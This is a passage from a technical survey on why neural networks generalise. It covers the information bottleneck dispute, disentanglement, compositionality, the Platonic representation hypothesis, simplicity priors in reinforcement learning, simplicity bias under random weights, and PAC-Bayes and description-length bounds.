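The first term is the information the code keeps about the input, the second is the information it keeps about the target, and β sets their relative weight.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely pictures, each showing a cat or a dog in front of one of eight backgrounds, and the target is the animal. Each picture then contains four bits of information, one for the animal and three for the background.

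| Code | I(X; T) | I(T; Y) | Objective at β = 2 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| The animal only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| The same symbol for every picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2, the best of these codes keeps the animal and drops the background. At β = 0.5, the penalty for storing a bit about the animal exceeds the reward, so the best code stores no information.

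Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this principle to neural networks with several layers, each of which has its own code. They argued that compression is "necessary for generalization". A finite sample gives a good estimate of how informative a code is about the target only if the code is simple. For instance, if a code gives nearly every training picture its own symbol, the sample cannot show which answer usually goes with each symbol.

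Two years later, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained 50 small networks to classify patterns of 12 binary inputs. During training, they estimated each layer's mutual information with the input and with the target. The layers first gained information about both, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the compression phase, and supporters of the theory credited it with the networks' good generalisation.

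### The dispute over the compression phase

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper) traced the compression phase to how it was measured. A network without noise computes its code exactly from the input, so when both are continuous, the mutual information between them is generally infinite. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had obtained a finite number by sorting each unit's output into 30 bins, which the network itself does not use.

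The units in the original experiment used the tanh function, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Small weights keep the outputs near zero, and larger weights spread them over more bins. When the weights become very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so nearly all inputs fall into two bins and the measured information drops to about one bit. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU units, whose positive outputs have no upper limit, and found no compression phase in those layers. They also found that networks could generalise without compressing, and that some networks compressed but failed to generalise.

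The measurement can also differ between networks that make identical predictions. For example, the rescaling from the argument about sharp minima can make a ReLU unit's outputs ten times larger without changing the network's function. The outputs then spread over ten times as many bins of the same width, which adds about 3.3 bits to the measured information without affecting generalisation.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that critics replied that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Using better estimators, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression in networks with several unbounded activation functions other than ReLU. ReLU networks compressed in only some runs, and sometimes did so before they fitted the data. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow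 in Deep Neural Networks*, cites a study in which ReLU networks compressed only when their training penalised large weights. These results refute the claim that only saturating units compress, but they do not establish a general law of compression. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that in noiseless networks the compression term is constant or infinite.

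Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the infinities by using units that output only 0 or 1. Even with such units, an estimate from N samples cannot exceed log₂ N bits, or 13.3 bits for 10,000 test images. A layer of 20 binary units has about a million possible codes, too many for a reliable estimate from 10,000 images. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore focused on layers of at most ten units. They trained 375 networks on four datasets.

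Most of the networks Nothnagel and Geiger studied compressed their representations. In one that recognised handwritten digits with 96.8% accuracy, the last hidden layer ended up with barely more than ten patterns, about one for each digit. But across training runs with different penalties on the weights, greater compression was not reliably associated with higher accuracy on new cases. Of the 19 layers with a reported correlation, greater compression was associated with significantly higher accuracy in four and significantly lower accuracy in twelve, though two of the twelve had too few samples for a reliable estimate. The direction of the correlation could change with the architecture, even on the same images. One explanation Nothnagel and Geiger offer is that a code can become shorter by losing either irrelevant details or information about the answer.

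This is good evidence against the claim that compression is necessary, at least for small networks. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves a weaker claim, that limiting the mutual information between input and code is one way to control a network's performance on new cases, though not a necessary one. The paper's error bound also depends on the simplicity of the encoder.

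### Mutual information is not program length

Such a bound has to include the encoder because mutual information measures only how much information about the input the code keeps, not how complex the encoding rule is. For example, suppose all 16-bit inputs are equally likely. An encoder that looks up an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for each input in a table produces a code with at most one bit of mutual information with the input, but the table takes 65,536 bits to write down. An encoder that copies its input produces a code with 16 bits of mutual information, but its program takes only a few bits.

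A bottleneck that limits only the size of the code would favour the table over the copying encoder. If the table contains the correct labels for the training cases and random guesses for the rest, its one-bit code fits the training data perfectly but is useless on new cases. A limit on program length would rule out this table but allow the copying encoder, which by itself does nothing to help the decoder.

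Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible recoding. If someone encrypted the one-bit animal code together with the background, using a fixed secret key, the encrypted code would contain exactly as much information about the picture and the animal as before. A short program with the key could still recover the animal, but to a learner without the key, the patterns would look as random as the output of a pseudorandom generator. The two codes are therefore very different for the transfer argument, although they have the same information bottleneck score.

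### Codes with separate parts

Giving each cause of the data its own unit might keep the decoder short for many tasks. In a code for pictures of objects, one unit would represent size, another colour, and so on, so a task that depends only on size could use a decoder that reads a single unit. Researchers call such a code disentangled. Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation and LOCOCODE had a similar aim in the 1990s.

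Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that statistical independence cannot identify this code. Suppose that size z₁ and colour z₂ are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The units u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. A decoder that first undoes this rotation produces the same pictures from them with the same probabilities, yet each new unit mixes size with colour. No amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to any number of units with independent distributions.

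Their experiments, which involved training more than 12,000 models, were consistent with the theorem. The random starting weights and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no clear sign that disentangled codes let a learner solve later tasks from fewer examples.

A preference for short programs can decide between the two representations, because the decoder for u₁ and u₂ needs the rotation as an extra step. However, the language determines which decoder needs the extra step, as it does with f₁ and f₂. The theorem therefore shows that a further assumption is necessary, such as a fixed measure of description length.

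Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019), in *A theory of incremental compression*, prove a related result for individual strings. They repeatedly look for the shortest function that reproduces the string from a remainder, where the function and remainder together are shorter than the string. For a string that begins with a thousand ones, such a function might write a given number of ones and then copy the rest. The functions share almost no information, and the length of the total description is close to the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Compression can therefore produce independent parts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are the parts a person would name.

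### Compositional codes as short descriptions

Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, use description length to define when a representation has meaningful parts. Let Z be the codes that a network gives to a set of inputs. The shortest program for Z may first write a symbolic sentence for each input, such as "small red square", and then translate the sentences into codes. If W stands for these sentences, the compositionality of Z is

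K(Z) / K(Z | W).

The ratio is high if the codes express a lot and yet follow from their sentences by a simple rule.

An example is a set of 10,000 drawings, each with one of ten shapes, ten colours and ten sizes, chosen at random. A sentence giving a drawing's shape, colour and size takes about ten bits, so the sentences for all the drawings take about 100,000 bits. In a compositional code, each shape, colour and size has its own block of 100 arbitrary bits, and a drawing's code is its three blocks in a row. The 30 blocks take 3,000 bits, so the ratio of the bits for the sentences and blocks together to the bits for the blocks alone is about 103,000/3,000, or 34. In an unstructured code, each of the 1,000 combinations has its own 300 arbitrary bits. The table of these codes takes 300,000 bits and replaces the blocks in the ratio, which is then about 400,000/300,000, or 1.3.

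Both codes use 300 bits for every drawing, but the rules behind them differ in length, and this affects generalisation. Someone who knows that the structured code has three blocks can learn all 30 possible blocks from ten well-chosen drawings, then write down the codes of the other 990 combinations. With the unstructured code, they cannot work out any of the others from those ten. The definition makes precise why compositional codes should help with new combinations, but because it relies on the shortest program, nobody can compute it exactly for a real network.

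### Whether different networks arrive at the same code

If simplicity favours one representation over all others, separate networks should end up with similar ones. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging in this way. They argue that networks are biased towards simple fits to the data and that this bias is stronger in larger networks, which should therefore converge on a smaller set of solutions. They also argue that only a few representations can serve many tasks at once.

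"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) measures how similarly two networks represent the same set of pictures. For each picture, it finds the ten others with the nearest codes in each network, then calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. Vision networks that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models were given captions instead of the pictures, and the better models agreed more with the vision networks. The highest score between a language model and a vision network was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,000 pictures, so the agreement is real but far from complete.

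A comparison based on distances ignores rotations of the code, because rotations leave all distances unchanged. Two networks could therefore match perfectly even if one has separate units for size and colour and the other mixes them.

Later tests gave mixed results. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate one model's text codes into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both. For some pairs of models, the cosine similarity between translated and actual codes reached 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons. For instance, if two networks give 1,000 pictures random codes of a million numbers each, all the pictures are almost equally far apart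 in both, and a measure that compares whole tables of similarities gives a nearly perfect score. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in such overall measures disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

There is some convergence, but it does not establish that simpler representations generalise better. Networks could converge only because they have similar designs and learn from similar data. Convergence also does not guarantee good generalisation, because several networks can make the same mistake.

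### Simple actions and simple dynamics

The studies so far mostly measure how simple a trained network's representation is. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, researchers have added simplicity to the training objective and tested whether the agent does better.

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, rewarded agents for compressible sequences of actions. They started from soft actor-critic, a standard method that gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. In their version, the reward at each step becomes

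reward − α · ( log π(action | state) + extra bits ),

where π is the agent's probability for the action, α sets the weight of the penalty, and "extra bits" is how much longer the compressed record of recent actions becomes when the action joins it. The compressor is LZ4, an ordinary program for shrinking files, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. Walking and running repeat the same movements, so good solutions to such tasks should compress well.

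The LZ4 agent learned faster than the standard agent on most of eight simulated control tasks and never did worse. A second agent, whose compressor was a neural network that learned alongside it, found even simpler behaviour but received only about 75% as much reward as the LZ4 agent on the running and hopping tasks. When Saanum and colleagues added noise to the agents' observations, the LZ4 agent still received the most reward. However, it kept 28% of its noise-free reward while the standard agent kept 30%, so the LZ4 agent's advantage under noise came largely from its higher reward without noise.

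In a more direct test of the prior, an agent acted normally for 15 steps, then chose its actions using only the LZ4 compression algorithm, favouring those that took fewer bits to encode. On two running tasks, this worked almost as well as the learned sequence model. Favouring compressible actions evidently suits these tasks because good behaviour in them is repetitive. A task that requires a long, irregular series of actions would be a harder test.

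Saanum, Dayan and Schulz (2024), in *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, moved the penalty to the agent's model of the world. Such a model encodes the current observation as z and predicts how an action a will change z. Their method first extracts from z and a a small summary h, and predicts the change from h and a alone. With z′ as the code of the next observation, the training objective is

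‖ z′ − (z + predicted change) ‖² + β · ‖h‖².

The second term limits how much the effect of an action can depend on the state. (A further term or a change to the training prevents the network from encoding every observation as zero, which would make prediction trivially easy.)

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any square of a 10 by 10 grid. If the code consists of the two coordinates, "move right" adds one to the first coordinate except at the right edge. Predicting the change then requires only the information about whether the object is at that edge, which averages 0.47 bits. If the code places the squares at arbitrary points, each move has its own direction and length, and the prediction requires about 6.3 bits. Both codes identify the position completely, so the penalty simplifies the dynamics without shortening the code.

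In the experiments, penalising z directly and leaving out h made prediction substantially worse on the three datasets tested. With the penalty on h, the model made more accurate long-range predictions in five of six environments. It also handled new conditions better. After training on scenes with nine moving objects, it was more accurate than the unpenalised model on scenes with one to seven.

The results for earning rewards are less uniform. The penalty helped in four of five control tasks and in several with distracting videos in the background. On 26 Atari games, the average score rose from 61.5% to 67.1% of the human level, but the penalised agent scored higher in 10 games and lower in 16. If one game, *UpNDown*, is excluded from the published scores, the average falls by about one percentage point.

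Neither paper uses a theorem about universal induction. The 2023 paper cites Solomonoff's 1964 article for the general value of simplicity, and Schmidhuber's history compression for the point that likely sequences take few bits to encode. The 2024 paper cites Ha and Schmidhuber's work on world models but not Solomonoff. The older theory motivates these methods, and the evidence for them is their performance.

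### What a later task may need

Some of the losses on Atari show that simplification can discard information the agent needs. In *Boxing*, the agent does not control its opponent, whose movements are hard to predict from the agent's own actions. The penalty encourages the model to leave out these movements, although the score depends on them. A weaker penalty worked better in *Boxing*, and in *Pong* the penalty did not improve prediction. Saanum and colleagues obtained better predictions on the Atari games they tested by applying the penalty to only half of the code.

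With the 16 pictures of cats and dogs, the loss can be calculated exactly. The best code at β = 2 keeps only the animal. If a second task asks whether the picture was taken indoors, and half of the backgrounds are indoors, a decoder given only this code is right half the time. More examples do not help, because no processing can restore information that the encoder has dropped. The learner has to return to the pictures and train a new encoder, so learning the first task has not reduced the work of learning the second.

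Whether the bottleneck method can safely discard information depends on the target. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of learning without labels, describes the method as extracting only what the input reveals about the target. If the target in the example included both the animal and the location, the best code at β = 2 would keep two bits and serve both tasks, but it would fail on a third task that needed the exact background. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby report that when there is too little data, the compression phase also removes information relevant to the original task.

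A learner that doesn't know its later tasks can instead compress without loss, as history compression does, or keep everything and arrange it for easy use later. Language models seem to do the latter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point to recent proofs that transformers, which most language models use, preserve all the information in the input in their internal representations, if one treats the values as exact real numbers. Such a model therefore need not have discarded the rest of the text for the few thousand bits to adapt it to school mathematics.

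## Whether neural networks prefer simple functions, 2017 to 2026

A large network can fit its training data with an enormous range of functions, even if its internal representation keeps all the information in the input. Much recent research on why networks generalise therefore examines which of these functions training tends to find, and whether they are simple.

### Networks that fit random labels

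Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. Random labels are unrelated to the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising each one.

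| Network | Weights | Random labels: accuracy in training | Random labels: accuracy on new cases | True labels: accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

Guessing would get 10% of the labels right. The researchers kept the same training settings, and fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

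An error bound that depends only on the set of functions a network can compute must hold for both the true labels and the random ones. The generalisation gap on random labels is about 90 percentage points, so such a bound cannot guarantee a smaller gap on the true labels, where Inception's gap is only 14 points. Restricting the set to functions that training reaches doesn't solve this, because the same training procedure also reached functions that fit random labels. Penalties on large weights and extra training images made by cropping don't explain why Inception generalises on the true labels either, since using both raised its accuracy on new images only from 85.8% to 89.1%.

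This argument does not apply to a bound that gives each function its own guarantee. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and listing random labels for them from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A function that fits those labels almost certainly needs a description about that long, even for someone who has the photographs. With 50,000 examples, the description-length bound is vacuous for descriptions longer than about 144,000 bits, so it gives no guarantee for this function. A function that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description. The open question is then whether training finds such a function when one exists.

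### How often each function appears

One way to study which functions a neural network is biased towards is to set its weights at random instead of training it. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term parameter–function map for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Many settings can compute the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

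A single unit is enough to show this. Suppose it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. There are 16 possible functions of two binary inputs. Twelve settings always output 0 and four always output 1. Eleven other functions have one setting each, and the remaining three have none. A setting picked at random gives a constant function 59% of the time, although only two of the 16 functions are constant.

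Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same with a larger network, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 · r), so the most common one appeared about once in 89 draws. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no repeats.

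To measure simplicity, they wrote each function as the string of its 128 outputs and applied a compression method by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. The method reads the string and starts a new "word" whenever the next stretch has not occurred before. They used the resulting Lempel–Ziv complexity as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. It is the number of words, averaged over forward and backward readings, times log₂ 128 = 7. A constant string scores 7 by definition, and an alternating string of 0s and 1s scores about 21.

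All the functions that appeared often had low scores. The probabilities were consistent with a rule that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for many kinds of map,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a · K̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The reason for a rule like this is that a function with high probability has a short description, consisting of the map and a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits.

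This argument gives only an upper limit on each function's probability, so it doesn't show that any simple function is common, or that the probabilities differ at all. The description of the map also counts towards the total, and a program that evaluates a neural network may well be longer than the 128 bits it takes to list a function's outputs. At this size, the evidence for the preference therefore comes more from the measurement than from the theorem.

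When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on part of a function's outputs, its error on the rest increased with the function's complexity score. On truly random functions, it did no better than guessing. The error still increased with complexity when they used only targets with as many ones as zeros, which suggests that the pattern isn't due only to the network favouring functions that give nearly the same output everywhere.

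### Weakening the preference

These results leave open whether the preference for simple functions causes the good generalisation or only accompanies it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this by changing the strength of the preference. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units, which are "ordered" when the random starting weights are small and "chaotic" when they are large. In a chaotic network, two nearly identical inputs end up with very different internal codes. Chaotic networks can compute the same set of functions as ordered ones, but they favour simple functions less strongly than ordered ones do.

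Mingard and colleagues trained ordered and chaotic networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. When the target was simple, the ordered network made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. It tended to learn functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic network learned functions more complex than the target. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Picking at random among all the functions that fit did no better than chance on any target.

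The researchers estimate that the chaotic network's simplest functions are still each about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ functions, each of these has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The effect of a preference for simple functions depends on how it compares with the number of functions at each level of complexity. That number grows as about 2^K, since each extra bit of description doubles it. In the ordered network, the probability of a single function falls as about 2^(−K). The two cancel, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, and the data can determine which level it learns. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, the functions of complexity 120 would together be 1,024 times as likely as those of complexity 20. A learner with a slightly weaker preference for simplicity can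 therefore find complicated functions nearly always.

Mingard and colleagues also compared this preference with the classical remedy of restricting the set of functions. They discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a complexity limit. All the learners had their lowest error when the limit was just high enough to admit the target. As the limit rose, the random picker's error grew steadily, while the ordered network's error hardly changed. The ordered network's preference for simple functions therefore had the same effect as the limit, without excluding any functions.

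### Predicting what training finds

Networks do not get their weights by random sampling. They usually get them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a form of gradient descent that computes each step from a small random part of the data. SGD might have preferences of its own, so Mingard and colleagues tested whether they could predict its results without modelling it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending with a function of complexity K after m training examples should be proportional to

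P(K) · average of (1 − error)^m.

P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K. The second factor is the chance that such a function fits the training data, averaged over the five functions of that complexity with the lowest error. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples.

The prediction captured the main trends in 1,000 runs of a variant of SGD, for both kinds of network, several targets and several sizes of training set. In this small system, the architecture and the spread of the starting weights largely explain which functions training finds.

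It is less clear how far this extends to larger networks. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, larger starting weights again led to more complex functions and more errors. However, these systems are too big for the Bayesian calculation, so researchers cannot rule out that the larger weights harmed learning in some other way. Valle Pérez and colleagues had compared two variants of SGD with random sampling on the small network. The results agreed closely for one assumed spread of the weights, but much less closely for a smaller spread. Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to what they call the first-order question of why such flexible networks generalise at all. Differences between one good network and another may well depend on SGD.

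### Why random weights favour small networks

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that redundancy is enough to explain why so many settings of the weights compute simple functions, which the measurements leave unexplained. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network produces the correct labels. They then consider a much wider "student" network, whose weights are all redrawn at random until it fits the training data.

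Suppose both networks have 100 inputs and one hidden layer, with 5 hidden units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. Each weight takes one of four values, including zero, so it needs two bits. The student copies the teacher if five of its units have the same incoming and outgoing weights as the teacher's units and the other 995 outgoing weights are zero. This fixes 500 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights. The remaining 99,500 incoming weights can take any value, because their units don't affect the output. A random student therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least 4^(−1,500), or 2^(−3,000).

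If p is this probability, the student needs at most about 1/p draws before it fits the data. It is in effect choosing from about 1/p functions that were fixed before the data arrived, so the counting argument of 1987 applies. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With both at 0.05, that is about 42,000 examples. Counting all the settings of the student's 101,000 weights would give 2.8 million, and the teacher's own size would give about 14,000. A uniform choice of weights thus favours functions that need few units, although nobody designed it to do so.

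The theorem depends on the existence of a narrow teacher. ResNet18 has a 30% error on ImageNet, and the formula would account for that error if there were a teacher with an eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 weights. Buzaglo and colleagues cannot check whether such a teacher exists, because training a network that small might fail to find the right weights even if they exist. The theorem also applies to networks drawn at random, rather than networks trained with SGD. Buzaglo and colleagues cite experiments in which both kinds of network generalised about equally well, but drawing networks at random is feasible only with a few dozen training examples.

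Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proposes a different mechanism, which concerns the weights at the end of training. The paper compares circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Suppose the smallest circuit that computes a function to within an error of ε has about ε^(−γ) gates. If γ is 3, halving the error takes eight times as many gates.

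When γ is above 2, an average of many functions is no harder to compute than the functions themselves, up to a constant factor. A random sample of about 1/ε² members is enough to estimate the average. If a single accurate member already needs more gates than that, combining many crude versions with a few accurate ones takes few more gates than one accurate version. The functions with small circuits therefore form a nearly convex set, meaning that mixtures of its members also belong to it. No known method for finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is much better than trying circuits one by one, but gradual improvement has a better chance of working on a convex set.

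For networks, Jacot defines a quantity R, roughly the sum of the sizes of all the weights, with a weight counting for more if the output depends strongly on it. One can delete all but about R²/ε² of the connections and change the output by no more than ε. Jacot proves that any function a network with a small R can compute also has a small circuit, and that a partial converse holds for functions that vary smoothly. A learner that minimises R is guaranteed only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size, so if a thousand gates would be enough, the circuit could have up to about a million.

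Nobody has proved that gradient descent minimises R, and Jacot lists such a proof as a goal for future work. The proof would also concern a different kind of simplicity from Kolmogorov's. A circuit needs a gate for every operation, so a function with a short program but a long running time counts as complex, much as it does under the speed prior.

### Error bounds for real networks

If networks favour functions that suit real data, it should be possible to prove that their error is small. Valle Pérez and colleagues used McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem, with the probabilities of functions under random weights as the prior. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights labels all m training cases correctly. For a learner that samples at random from the functions that fit, the expected error on new cases satisfies

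−ln(1 − error) ≤ ( ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ) ) / (m − 1).

They estimated P with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. Each dataset had 10,000 training cases, and the ten classes were merged into two groups, so that guessing gives an error of 50%:

| Data | Network | Error on new cases | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
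| Clothing | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Clothing | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rule out high error rates for digits and clothing but almost nothing for CIFAR-10. They also correspond to code lengths. Listing 10,000 labels from two groups takes 10,000 bits. A bound of 13.4% corresponds to a P of roughly 2^(−2,000), so a code based on the network's bias shortens the list of digit labels to about 2,000 bits, but it shortens the CIFAR-10 list only to about 9,500. When Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random ones, the bounds rose along with the actual errors.

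These figures depend on the assumption that SGD behaves like random sampling and on the assumed spread of the weights. With the much smaller spread that the researchers measured in trained networks, every bound was above 50%.

Compressing the trained network avoids the assumption about SGD. The small Inception network takes about 53 million bits to store at 32 bits per weight. For the counting argument to guarantee an error of at most 20% from 50,000 examples, a network with no training errors must be described in about 14,400 bits or fewer, or one bit for every 114 weights. The compressed network must still fit the data, and the guarantee covers only that network, not the original. Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless obtained non-vacuous bounds for compressed networks in 2022, which they described in their paper's title as "so tight that they can explain generalization". Buzaglo and colleagues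 point out that their theorem needs no compression, since it is enough that a small teacher exists.

### Penalising complexity during training

Changing a network's starting weights can make its function simpler or more complex, but only indirectly. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the function's complexity directly and add this measure to the training objective.

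They take two training cases and blend one gradually into the other, recording the network's output along the way. They then fit a polynomial to this curve, written as a sum of standard polynomials T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on of increasing degree, with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. The *effective degree* is

|c₁| · 1 + |c₂| · 2 + |c₃| · 3 + …,

averaged over many pairs of cases. For instance, an output that changes along a straight line as 0.5 + 0.4T₁ has an effective degree of 0.4. A small ripple of 0.2T₅ on top of it raises this to 1.4.

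Because effective degree depends only on the network's outputs, it avoids the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against flatness. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 settings, it was more closely correlated with the generalisation gap than sharpness or weight size were. In a larger model adapted to ImageNet with blended training images, flatter minima went with larger generalisation gaps, while a lower effective degree still went with smaller ones.

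A correlation of this kind could have many causes, so the result of the penalty matters more. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that penalising the effective degree during training consistently improved generalisation in image classification, text classification, the adaptation of models that link pictures with text, and reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence that pushing networks towards simpler functions can help, where "simpler" means changing smoothly between training cases. It is weaker evidence for the benefit of functions with short descriptions, because a function with a single sudden jump can have a short description but a high effective degree.

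### Whether the word "simplicity" explains anything

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may have such preferences but argue that this does not yet explain why networks generalise. They find that in many accounts, researchers identify a preference among functions that fit the data equally well, describe it as a preference for simplicity, and then take for granted that simplicity improves generalisation.

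Linear models show how the first two steps work. Suppose there is one training example, in which every feature equals 1 and the correct output is 1. With a single feature, the weight has to be 1. With 100 features, any weights that add up to 1 will fit, and gradient descent that starts from zero sets each of them to 0.01. Of all the solutions that fit, this one has the smallest overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its size is 0.1, compared with 1 for the single-feature model, so a larger model can contain a solution that is simpler in this sense. Mikhail Belkin and others use the same idea to explain double descent, the finding that as a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises until the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again.

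Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the third step. The classical theorem about VC dimension connects the simplicity of a *class* of functions with a small generalisation gap, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. They argue that without one, calling a function "simple" disguises a substantive assumption about which functions are good as an application of Occam's razor.

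They add that classical guarantees cannot cover a network that fits noisy labels perfectly. If at least 10% of labels are unpredictable errors, such a network makes no errors on its training data but is wrong on at least 10% of new cases with the same noise. So its generalisation gap is at least 10 percentage points, however much data it is trained on.

Andrew Gordon Wilson takes the opposite view in *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different* (2025). He argues that three ingredients are enough to reproduce what networks do: a flexible set of functions, a training objective that requires a good fit, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit. He supports the last ingredient with the description-length bound, measuring length by Kolmogorov complexity, and with his and his colleagues' finding, in work with Goldblum, that neural networks can compress the labels of many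 real datasets.

The bound gives each function a guarantee that depends on the function's own length, so it looks like the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. They discuss Lotfi and colleagues' version and reply that it is tight only if functions that are short under the chosen prior fit the data. Whether they do depends on the learning problem, so the explanation also rests on an assumption about the problem.

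This reply is weaker than it seems, because the classical theorem has the same limitation. Both theorems bound only the gap between training and test error, and neither assumes that the world is simple. For the test error to be small as well, the class must contain a good function, or a function with a short description must fit the data.

The objection applies more strongly to the word "simple" itself. As the example of the Anti-Occam learner suggests, the description-length bound does not depend on what people would call simple. The PAC-Bayes bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues requires only the probability that random weights produce the right labels, not a measure of complexity. If that probability is high, the network should generalise, whether or not anyone considers its function simple. Simplicity is used before the bound is applied, to describe which labels tend to have a high probability.

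### Three ways to close the gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three reasons why a preference for simple functions might be a good one, without endorsing any of them.

The first is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that we need a principle like it to make sense of induction. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that it helps explain the success of machine learning. They argue that this success may be evidence that the world is simple, but then the world's simplicity can't be used to explain the success without further support.

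The second explanation is that people make the data simple. People chose the ten classes of CIFAR-10, collected pictures that clearly belong to one of them, and reduced them all to the same size. This preparation may leave patterns that a flexible learner with the right preference can find, even though nobody puts them in by hand. The explanation works less well for language models, whose training text comes from the internet with little such preparation.

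The third is to give up on a general principle and look for assumptions that hold in one field at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs of the real world have very particular statistical regularities, such as patterns that recur at different scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the biases of ReLU networks are close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this something of a retreat, because it replaces one principle with a separate investigation for each field.

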